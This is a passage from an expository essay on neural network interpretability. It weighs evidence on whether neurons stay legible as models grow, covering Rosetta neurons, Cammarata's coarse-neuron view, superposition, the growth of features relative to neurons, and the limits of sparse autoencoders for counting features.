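Larger models also seem to have Rosetta neurons for more specialized subjects. The researchers took the 20 pieces of text that activated each Rosetta neuron most and sorted them into five categories by source. They divided each category's share of these texts by its share of the whole collection. About 12% of the collection's tokens came from code, so a ratio of 2 would mean that code made up 24% of the top texts.

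As Pythia models grew, code and mathematics became more common relative to this baseline, while general prose and conversation became less common. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of data for the same number of tokens, so the larger ones weren't trained on more code. Qwen2.5 showed a similar shift. Neurons without a match also had preferences, but these didn't shift consistently toward specialized subjects as the models grew.

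The allocation model offers a natural explanation for this shift. In the worked example, features ranked from about 50 to 500 are clean only in the larger network. If many features of code and mathematics are in that range, the larger network will have Rosetta neurons for them and the smaller one won't. But the categories are so broad that a neuron that fires on both Python and HTML would count as a code neuron. The shift is therefore better evidence of which subjects Rosetta neurons cover than of how selective they are.

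### Whether the model needs these neurons

In the smallest Pythia model used in the main comparisons, with 160 million parameters, 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons (about 7%) had a match in GPT-2. Dravid and colleagues switched all of them off and measured how well the model predicted text. For comparison, they switched off five random selections of 2,672 other neurons, spread across the layers in the same way. The model did much worse without its Rosetta neurons than without the randomly selected ones.

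*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* also found that switching off shared neurons significantly increased the loss, and that those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the model's predictions. This supports the idea that shared neurons tend to represent important features, but neither result shows whether Rosetta neurons become more important as models grow. Setting a neuron with larger activations to zero can also increase the loss more, whatever the neuron represents, and matching the control neurons by layer doesn't rule this out. Controls with similar activation strength would be more convincing.

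The researchers also tested whether a single Rosetta neuron was selective enough to be useful. They took functions in six programming languages, with JavaScript making up about 6% of the tokens. They scored each function by the neuron's average activation in Pythia-6.9B and kept the highest-scoring functions until they had as many tokens as the real JavaScript subset. They repeated this with a non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript.

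The F1 score in the table combines the fraction of chosen functions that were JavaScript with the fraction of JavaScript functions that the method found. A perfect selection scores 1. The researchers also trained GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript (lower is better). Its perplexity was 6.73 before this training.

| How the functions were chosen | F1 score | Perplexity after training |
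|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True language labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The non-Rosetta neuron often picked PHP and other web code. The Rosetta neuron did better than a standard data-selection method, which scored 0.83 even though it had examples of JavaScript. Asking Pythia-6.9B which language each function was in also scored 0.98, but it took about twice as long because it needed all 32 layers instead of the first half.

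This shows that a neuron can be highly selective in a fairly large model. The researchers chose both neurons using a different set of text, before they looked at the code collection, so they didn't pick the Rosetta neuron for its score on the test. But the experiment compares only one neuron of each kind, at one model size, so it doesn't show how many Rosetta neurons are this selective, or whether a smaller model would have one that is equally selective.

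### An exception in DINOv3

The DINOv3 family of vision models doesn't follow the trend. When the researchers matched these models with image generators, the number of Rosetta neurons didn't rise steadily with model size, though it had for DINOv2, the previous generation. They suggest the cause is a training change that encourages DINOv3's internal representations to match statistics from earlier in training.

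*DINOv3* (2025) describes this change under the name Gram anchoring. During long training runs, the model became better at classifying whole images but worse at tasks that depend on details, such as outlining each object. The developers fixed this by computing the similarity between each pair of patches in every image and penalizing the model when those similarities drifted from the ones an earlier version of the model produced. The features can still change as long as the similarities stay the same. For example, rotating all the patch features together does not affect the penalty.

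That makes it unclear why the penalty would disrupt individual neurons, though it could still affect them indirectly. A bigger problem for the explanation is that the developers applied Gram anchoring only to their largest model, which has about 7 billion parameters. They trained the smaller models to imitate the large one, without Gram anchoring. This training might pass on some of the effects of Gram anchoring, but there is no direct evidence of this yet.

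Imitation isn't an obvious explanation either, because DINOv2 also includes small models trained to imitate a larger one. Comparing the 7-billion-parameter model just before and after Gram anchoring would at least show whether the penalty changes the number of Rosetta neurons.

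## The view that most neurons are legible at every size

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks most neurons in a large model are legible, whereas on the polarization view most are mixtures that are hard to describe. Cammarata also thinks researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. On this view, which the October 2026 essay calls a working hypothesis, a network that runs short of neurons develops coarser ones, like the single neuron for all cars in the earlier example, instead of packing unrelated things together.

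### Coarse neurons and mixed neurons

Suppose a network has to recognize three kinds each of car, dog and boat with only three neurons. It could use one neuron for all the cars, one for all the dogs and one for all the boats, or it could have each neuron respond to one kind of car, one kind of dog and one kind of boat. Each neuron responds to three of the nine kinds in both cases, so if the kinds are equally common, the activation sparsity is the same. With nine neurons, either network could use a separate neuron for each kind. Measuring how rarely neurons fire therefore isn't enough to distinguish coarse neurons, as in the first case, from mixed ones, as in the second. Someone also has to judge whether the things that share a neuron belong together.

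Training loss can be lower when a neuron groups related features than when it groups unrelated ones. In the earlier model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, suppose that A and B are related: half the time they are followed by the same next token, and otherwise each is followed by its own. C and D are related in the same way. The average loss is 1.04 if the neuron fires for A and B, and 1.39 if it fires for A and C.

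Under superposition, the best features to overlap are those that seldom occur together, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Cammarata describes this as a second learning principle, which networks supposedly switch to when they run out of neurons, and argues that the evidence for the switch was mistaken.

### InceptionV1 at different sizes

The main evidence about size comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that early interpretability researchers used as a test case. They found almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames weak tools and architectural problems that made the later layers overflow. With newer architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly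 legible at every size, though the smaller ones had coarser concepts.

This is good evidence that architecture affects legibility, but weaker evidence about size. A score near 100% can barely rise, so it can't show whether neurons become more selective as the network grows. An image classifier is also an easier case than a language model. InceptionV1's last layer originally had 1,024 neurons, and the network only has to sort images into 1,000 categories, while a language model has no fixed list of things to tell apart.

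According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, Cammarata also cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Information couldn't bypass the layer because the network has no residual stream there. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered round shapes that the original layer had divided more finely.

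The result fits the coarse-neuron view, but superposition doesn't clearly predict a different one. In the toy models, features share a dimension only when they are rare, and curves and circles are common in photographs. A harder test would narrow a late layer, where features such as a particular breed of dog are rare.

### The cat-and-car neuron and the car among the dogs

The cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, comes from InceptionV1. Researchers used to study such a neuron by adjusting the pixels of an artificial image until the image activated it as strongly as possible. 高 explains that this can mislead, because InceptionV1 learned from so many pictures of cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appear in the artificial images. Cammarata's team constrained the process to follow the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked for what suppresses it most. They concluded that the neuron detects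 V shapes, including fox faces, flames and pointed car fronts, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it.

If that is right, the neuron was always selective for a property that nobody had thought to name. The V-shape description also covers images that "cats and cars" doesn't, such as fireboats spraying water in a V, which makes it better evidence than a phrase that only links the two original examples.

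The other example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car signal in a combination of unrelated neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. In Cammarata's account, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera and send signals to both the car and dog circuits. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the structure that the superposition explanation requires.

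These rereadings weaken the original case for superposition in image models, though they don't affect the toy-model results. Other odd neurons remain. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Dreyer and colleagues that a neuron in the next-to-last layer of the image classifier ResNet50 responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. ResNet50 has residual connections, which help deep networks learn, so InceptionV1's architectural problems don't obviously explain this neuron. But about 20 of the layer's 2,048 neurons could be like this even if 99% were legible.

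### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron was mixing unrelated things.

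Each thing in a chain can be related to the next while the first and last have little in common. 高 gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. By the usual definition, a neuron that responds to dogs and broccoli is polysemantic, even if each step that led there made sense. Cammarata's main claim is therefore about *why* things share a neuron, and one can accept that explanation and still call the neuron polysemantic.

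The explanation is testable. If the neuron's features form a chain, the intermediate links, such as "diy", should activate it too, and the offshoots should appear in order during training. Arbitrary packing wouldn't produce these patterns. Cammarata reports seeing this growth in every case examined. But people are good at finding a link between almost any two things, so it would help to know how often they find an equally convincing chain between things chosen at random.

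### How to count a neuron's jobs

Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many also have minor offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and roughly 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters. By contrast, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found under 2% of neurons interpretable in 2023.

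The audit counts the positive and negative poles of each neuron separately. If every neuron in a layer responded to one thing when positive and to something unrelated when negative, every pole would have one job even though every neuron had two. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons have two such poles, and many of those could still have two unrelated jobs.

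Counting poles makes sense because later layers can tell a positive activation from a negative one. But in the toy models, the simplest form of superposition is two features that share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, which an audit of poles would count as two clean units. A high share of clean poles is therefore compatible with at least this form of superposition.

The estimate also depends on how weak an activation the audit includes. Cammarata notes that weak activations tend to include more related things. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In smaller samples examined more closely, about 97% of neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

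But weak activations can add up. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on JavaScript, which makes up 0.1% of tokens, and an activation of 1 on Korean text, which makes up 5%. The strongest examples are all JavaScript, but Korean text accounts for five-sixths of the neuron's total activation. Whether this makes the neuron polysemantic depends on whether the model uses the weak activations.

Finally, someone has to decide how broad one job can be. Cammarata notes that closely related idioms in two languages could count as one thing or two, and thinks little in interpretability depends on the exact percentage. But this decision matters a lot for a claim about size. If "car" counts as one job in a small network and "red sports car" counts as one job in a large network, both neurons pass. With no limit on breadth, almost any coarse neuron would pass, so the share of legible neurons would stay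 high by definition.

### Predicting neurons from short descriptions

Some of these choices matter less if a description has to predict what a neuron does. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, took this approach with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This fits their finding, described earlier, that the model does nearly as well without its weaker activations, and it partly justifies concentrating on strong ones.

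To find a neuron's functions, they traced which earlier neurons drove it in different contexts and which later neurons used its output. They then clustered these small circuits into groups called modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method groups texts by how the model processes them, so it depends less on whether they seem related to a human reader.

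AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using a neuron's description, a second model distinguished passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that switching the neuron off had caused, counting only the damage that such a test could undo. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

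These are much stricter tests than asking whether a set of examples looks coherent. Still, 95% accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time in either direction, they will wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one they flag correctly. A description can also list several functions, so a neuron can be predictable without being selective. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions.

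inneratom-ai raises two problems with generalizing from this model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, whose blocks of neurons are the "experts" that a component called a router chooses for each token. Within the chosen experts, the test kept only 320 of 4,096 neurons (about 7.8%), but it left an additional expert that is always on untouched. Including that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

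The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only computer code to an expert, the neurons there can rarely respond to poetry. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead, which suggests that much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

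### What neurons write and which ones a task needs

Neurons with confusing inputs may still have simple outputs. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to study what neurons add to the residual stream. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced this tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Elie explains in *J-space, open models* that the method makes a small change to the residual stream at one layer and measures how the final layer responds. Averaging these responses over many positions and prompts gives a matrix J. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by J, and then by the model's output matrix, gives a score for each token that the neuron might promote.

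In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Researchers who study a neuron's inputs can miss this simplicity. For the "John" neuron described earlier, an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

A neuron whose two poles promote unrelated concepts still passes the test, because it never promotes both at once. The J-lens also expresses outputs as tokens, so it is less suited to features that no word or piece of a word captures well. Even so, researchers outside Goodfire have given the view useful support, and their result makes it harder to infer mixed outputs from mixed inputs.

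Arora and colleagues instead asked how few neurons a model needs for a task. They used pairs of phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent", after which Llama 3.1 8B has to choose between "are" and "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, kept the top-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average activations. They then measured how much of the original gap remained. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron set to its average, and 3.8 with only the chosen neurons working normally, those neurons have a faithfulness of 0.95.

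A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 MLP neurons was almost perfectly faithful on this task, and it was about as small as one built from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons often used the outputs of MLP layers instead of their neurons. Those outputs have no activation function acting on each dimension, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger. Using them may explain some of the earlier pessimism about neurons.

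A small circuit doesn't imply selective neurons, though, because each of the 200 neurons could also take part in hundreds of unrelated tasks. A second experiment comes closer to testing selectivity. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons represented particular steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

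### Counting several meanings in the same kind of neuron

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds more meanings per neuron. The method collects the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, and an AI agent writes a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue. A second agent breaks the explanation into single conditions, and a third groups them by meaning. A final agent refines a description of each group by checking its predictions against the neuron's real activations.

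| Model | Average number of meanings per neuron | Correlation between predicted and real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.39 to 0.52 |

The ranges cover the four layers tested in each model. The largest model has the most meanings per neuron and the least accurate descriptions, the opposite of what efficient coding predicts. But three models from different families can't establish a trend, and Qwen3-4B has about as many meanings per neuron as the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

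The gap between these counts and Cammarata's 90% probably comes from differences in how the two methods group related cues. "Iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" could easily be three groups in *NeuronScope* and one job with offshoots in Cammarata's audit. *NeuronScope*'s agents are also told to keep every plausible cue, which should raise the count. Weak activations probably don't explain the gap, because *NeuronScope* also starts from the strongest ones. Counting poles separately doesn't explain it either, because texts with large positive activations come from only one pole. The modest correlations are a reason for caution about both views, since even a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation in a neuron's activations.

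Other critics doubt that the essay makes models much easier to understand. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, because researchers could know what each neuron mainly does without knowing how millions of them work together.

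### How this view differs from polarization

Both views predict that a growing network will develop neurons for more specific things. They disagree about the rest of the population.

| As the network grows | Legible at every size | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons with one coherent concept | Stays high | Falls |
| Typical concept of a coherent neuron | Becomes narrower | Becomes narrower |
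| Neurons with no match in another model | Mostly coherent | Mostly mixed |

Most neurons could be legible at every size even though the share of Rosetta neurons falls. One model might divide cars by make and another by angle of view. Every car neuron in both models would then be legible, but few would have close counterparts in the other model. Larger models can make more distinctions, so they have more ways to differ.

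A bigger problem for Cammarata's view is that GPT-5.4 rated neurons without a match as less monosemantic in larger vision models. It rated each neuron using only that neuron's 20 most activating images, so weak activations can't explain the drop. It may have missed concepts that were unusually specialized or hard to name, like the V shape. But its ratings of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, even though their concepts probably became more specialized too.

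A better test would sample neurons at random from models of several sizes trained on the same data, such as the Pythia family, without first sorting them by whether they have a match. Judges who don't know the model's size would give each pole separate scores for coherence and breadth. They would also score decoys made by combining the top examples of two unrelated neurons. If they judged most decoys coherent, their standard would be too loose. Under a standard that rejects the decoys, Cammarata's view predicts that the share of coherent poles stays steady and their concepts get narrower as models grow, while polarization predicts that the share falls.

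Researchers could also check what coarse neurons leave out. If a small network has only one car neuron, they could test whether they can still identify the kind of car from the whole layer's activations. If they can, the layer represents the finer distinctions across several neurons, even though each neuron is legible, and the network could have both coarse, coherent neurons and superposition.

inneratom-ai plans a labeling study of the 90% claim. Their sparsity study already covers 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, so labeling neurons across that range could test the claim about size as well.

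## Whether useful features multiply faster than neurons

The efficient-coding prediction holds only if useful features multiply more slowly than neurons, while Dravid and colleagues assume that they multiply at least as fast. If the number of features were fixed, a growing network would eventually have a neuron for each and no longer need superposition. In Cammarata's view, the number of features relative to neurons determines how broad each neuron's concept has to be.

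### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* divides a language model's abilities into separate skills and gives a theory of how fast their number grows. It assumes that a model either has a skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence, or lacks it, and that networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. A larger network, or one trained on more text, also learns skills that are useful less often.

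The researchers tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Task frequency fell with rank as a power law with exponent 1.4. Networks with 10 to 500 neurons learned the tasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency. The average loss still fell smoothly with size, because it combined many separate jumps.

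Language models fit the theory less well. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of at just one. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, but they acknowledge that learning may not be discrete, in which case there would be no definite number of skills.

Frequency may also not determine the order in which networks learn skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. In the Domino model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), networks learn skills one after another, and the number learned is proportional to the number of training steps, regardless of how quickly frequency falls with rank. This prediction fits published scaling laws better in one respect, though the paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes scaling.

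### How features could outgrow neurons

If we treat each skill in the quantization model as one feature, we can estimate how many features a network can learn. Suppose the feature at rank r turns up in a fraction c/rᵃ of tokens, where c is a constant and frequency falls faster when a is larger. In D tokens of training text, that feature turns up about cD/rᵃ times. If a network needs q examples to learn a feature, the rarest one it can learn has rank (cD/q)^(1/a). The number of learnable features therefore grows as D^(1/a). If developers increase the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, P, the number of learnable features grows as P^(1/a).

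A model's neuron count grows more slowly than its parameter count, because each neuron in a wider model has more connections. If depth grows in proportion to width, the neuron count grows as the square of the width and the parameter count P as its cube, so the neuron count grows as P^(2/3). Across the models that Dravid and colleagues studied, parameters increased 300-fold and neurons about 50-fold, close to the 45-fold increase this rule predicts.

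Features multiply faster than neurons when 1/a is greater than 2/3, or equivalently when a is below 1.5. The table illustrates this for a model with 1,000 times as many parameters, with calculated rather than measured values. The first two values of a are rough estimates from the quantization paper.

| Value of a | Growth in features | Growth in neurons | Change in features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
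| 1.08 | 600-fold | 100-fold | 6 times as many |
| 1.24 | 260-fold | 100-fold | 2.6 times as many |
| 1.5 | 100-fold | 100-fold | no change |
| 2 | 32-fold | 100-fold | a third as many |

A growth rate doesn't determine whether features outnumber neurons at any particular model size. If a is 1.08 and a small model has one feature for every ten neurons, the model would need about 7,000 times as many parameters to have as many features as neurons.

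### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that features are discrete, that every feature takes the same number of examples to learn, and that one power law describes how often features occur, including the rarest ones. It also assumes that a network learns every feature it sees often enough, that the training text doesn't repeat, and that the model is an ordinary transformer in which every token passes through every MLP neuron. It compares totals for the whole model, so it applies to a typical layer only if features are spread over the layers in the same way at every size.

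Changing how the model grows, or what limits learning, moves the threshold a lot.

| What happens as the model grows | Features outgrow neurons if a is below |
|---|---|
| Width and depth grow together, text grows with parameters | 1.5 |
| Only width grows, text grows with parameters | 2 |
| Only depth grows, text grows with parameters | 1 |
| Width and depth grow together, text grows with the square root of parameters | 0.75 |
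| Text doesn't grow | never |
| Parameters limit learning, not text | any value |

The third row may matter for the largest models, which seemed in 2025 to be growing mainly in depth. If they are, neurons would multiply faster than features for any a above 1. The last row comes from another version of the quantization model, in which each skill uses a fixed number of parameters. Features then grow in proportion to P, so a model with 1,000 times as many parameters has ten times as many features per neuron if width and depth grow together. If both limits apply and a is above 1, the limit set by the text eventually becomes the tighter one, because P^(1/a) grows more slowly than P.

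Crowding in the residual stream has a different threshold, because the stream's width grows only as P^(1/3) when width and depth grow together. If the stream carries a constant share of the model's features, the number of features it carries grows faster than its width whenever a is below 3. With a between 1.5 and 3, feature directions would become more crowded in the stream while the number of features per neuron fell.

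### How quickly frequency falls

The quantization model links a to the loss. If a network has learned the n most common skills, the total frequency of the skills it lacks falls as n^−(a − 1). When the parameter count limits how many skills the network can learn, n is proportional to P, so a is 1 plus the exponent with which the loss falls. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) cites published exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 for language models, which would make a about 1.07 to 1.34. But if interference causes much of the loss, as Liu, Liu and Gore argue, we can't infer a from the loss.

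Frequencies in sparse autoencoders offer a more direct estimate of a. Michaud and colleagues ranked the dictionary entries of two autoencoders for Google's Gemma models by how often they were active. Frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of 0.74 and 0.57. The researchers take these figures as rough estimates of a − 1, which would put a at about 1.6 to 1.7, above the 1.5 threshold. By their own formula, however, the slope of a frequency curve should give a itself, so the figures seem to support a value far below the threshold. They also warn that dictionary entries may not correspond one-to-one with features. If several entries split a frequent feature between them, each is active less often than the feature, which makes the curve too flat and the estimate of a too low.

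Most of these estimates are between 1 and 1.5, as are the estimates from other autoencoders given earlier. They suggest that the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons if width and depth grow together, but more slowly if only depth grows. I wouldn't put much weight on either conclusion while the estimates depend so heavily on how researchers define a feature.

### Why small models forget rare tasks

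Dravid and colleagues found that the non-Rosetta neurons in larger Pythia models were less selective. This is a problem for the version of the calculation in which the amount of text limits the number of features. The Pythia models all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by that calculation the larger ones should learn no more features than the smaller ones, and their neurons should have fewer features to mix. Larger models may learn more from the same text, which would explain the result.

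In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied how this could happen. They started with a simple network that compresses its input into a limited number of dimensions and uses them for 32 regression tasks of different frequencies. They proved that the best network with N dimensions keeps the N features with the highest utility, where a feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature matters for that task. Learning rare tasks, or tasks that need many features, therefore takes a wider network. In the experiments, training narrow networks for up to ten times as long didn't help.

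A small example shows why more training isn't enough. Suppose the common tasks need three features, with utilities of 10, 5 and 2, and a rare task needs one with a utility of 1. A network with three dimensions shifts slightly toward the rare feature each time it trains on the rare task, but errors on the common tasks reverse this shift before the next rare example arrives. A network with four dimensions can represent all three common features and still have one dimension left. The common tasks then produce almost no further updates, so the rare feature can build up over many examples.

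To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples in a single batch. The total number of examples stayed the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next one, while wide networks retained more and built on it.

They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks, comparison according to a hidden order and modular addition, into the ordinary text. Both tasks used 100 arbitrary tokens. Each had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half for testing. Insertion rates ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower insertion rates, and they also did better on the test examples, so they hadn't just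 memorized the training set. When the researchers inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, the models learned the task less well.

The weight updates also fit this explanation. For the neurons with the largest gradients in the first MLP layer, the researchers compared the update from ordinary text with the update that would best improve performance on the comparison task. The cosine similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the small model, ordinary text often changed the same weights in ways that affected the task. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a complete account of why larger models learn more, and they didn't test models trained for unusually long.

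These results suggest that q, the number of examples a feature needs, falls as models grow. If q fell as P^(−0.2), for example, features would grow as P^(1.2/a) and the threshold for a would rise from 1.5 to 1.8. But the study tracks chosen tasks instead of counting everything a model learns. Its theory also can't show whether features outgrow dimensions, because the simple network is linear and keeps exactly one feature per dimension.

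### What larger dictionaries contain

Sparse autoencoders seem like the natural tool for counting features in real models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained them on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4 models, with up to 16 million dictionary entries for GPT-4. Their autoencoders kept only the k most active entries on each token. Reconstruction error fell as a power of the dictionary size toward a minimum above zero. In the formula they fitted for GPT-4 with k = 32, halving the part of the error that depends on dictionary size takes about 70 times as many entries. The curve has no visible point at which the dictionary has found every feature.

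They also compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family, keeping k at 32. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. We would expect this if larger models have more features, but it could have other causes. A larger model probably has more features active on each token, so 32 entries would capture less of its activity even if the total number of features were the same. Its residual stream also has more dimensions to reconstruct.

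Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then searched them for entries representing particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The larger dictionaries had entries for rarer concepts. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency was close to one divided by the number of entries that were ever active. By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion active entries.

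If a dictionary contains the n most common concepts and the rarest has a frequency of about 1/n, then frequency falls roughly as 1/rank, and a is about 1. Templeton and colleagues speculate about a link to Zipf's law, the finding that word frequencies often follow this pattern. But they trained the autoencoders on text much like the model's own training data, so they couldn't tell whether the order came from the model or the autoencoder. The largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though Claude could list them all.

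An experiment with artificial data suggests that the autoencoder could produce this pattern by itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with widely varying frequencies. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 entries, one for each feature. Three of the four types they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them very frequent, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Because the data contained every feature, the missing ones reflect the limits of the autoencoders. A concept's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned it.

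### Why dictionary size doesn't count features

Dictionaries can also contain more entries than there are features, because a feature with one entry in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one. This is called feature splitting. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a dictionary with 512 entries had one for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A dictionary with 4,096 entries had three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text, and one with 16,384 had many more. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one entry for San Francisco became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew.

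Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would reveal an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries merge into broader ones. If so, features would stop splitting once the dictionary had found them all. Nobody has found that point, and Bricken and colleagues also suggested that the "correct number of features" might not be well defined.

Some entries in larger dictionaries carry information that smaller dictionaries lack. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this with dictionaries for GPT-2 by adding entries from a larger one to a smaller one and checking whether the reconstruction improved. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, and adding entries like these usually improved the reconstruction.

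Other entries only combine existing ones. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each color and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each colored shape, so it needs only one to describe the blue square, which lowers the activity penalty. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, the first kind of dictionary has 200 entries and the second has 10,000, although the model represents the same colors and shapes either way. Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where an entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts related to science, famous people and Germany, among others.

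Splitting can continue even within a single feature if it takes up more than one dimension (a feature manifold). For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Michaud and colleagues showed that an autoencoder can cover a circle with more and more entries, each responding to a shorter arc, and lower its loss slightly each time. In a simulation where one common feature behaved like this, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

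This may be uncommon in practice. When the researchers let a feature's strength vary as well as its position on the manifold, which they consider more realistic, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra entries after about two per dimension. They leave open whether real dictionaries waste most of their entries this way.

Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using a single entry for each, without capturing any meaningful structure. So researchers can't use reconstruction error alone to decide when to stop adding entries.

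Autoencoder entries that seem interpretable may not reflect anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of entries, then use the descriptions to identify which tokens activated each entry. The scores on this task were often similar for trained and random models, especially at the larger sizes.

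One possible reason is that text is already sparse. Most words are rare, and a random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activity, which an autoencoder can pick out. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to around chance. The scores also rose with model size in the random networks, so a similar rise in trained models isn't evidence that they have learned more features.

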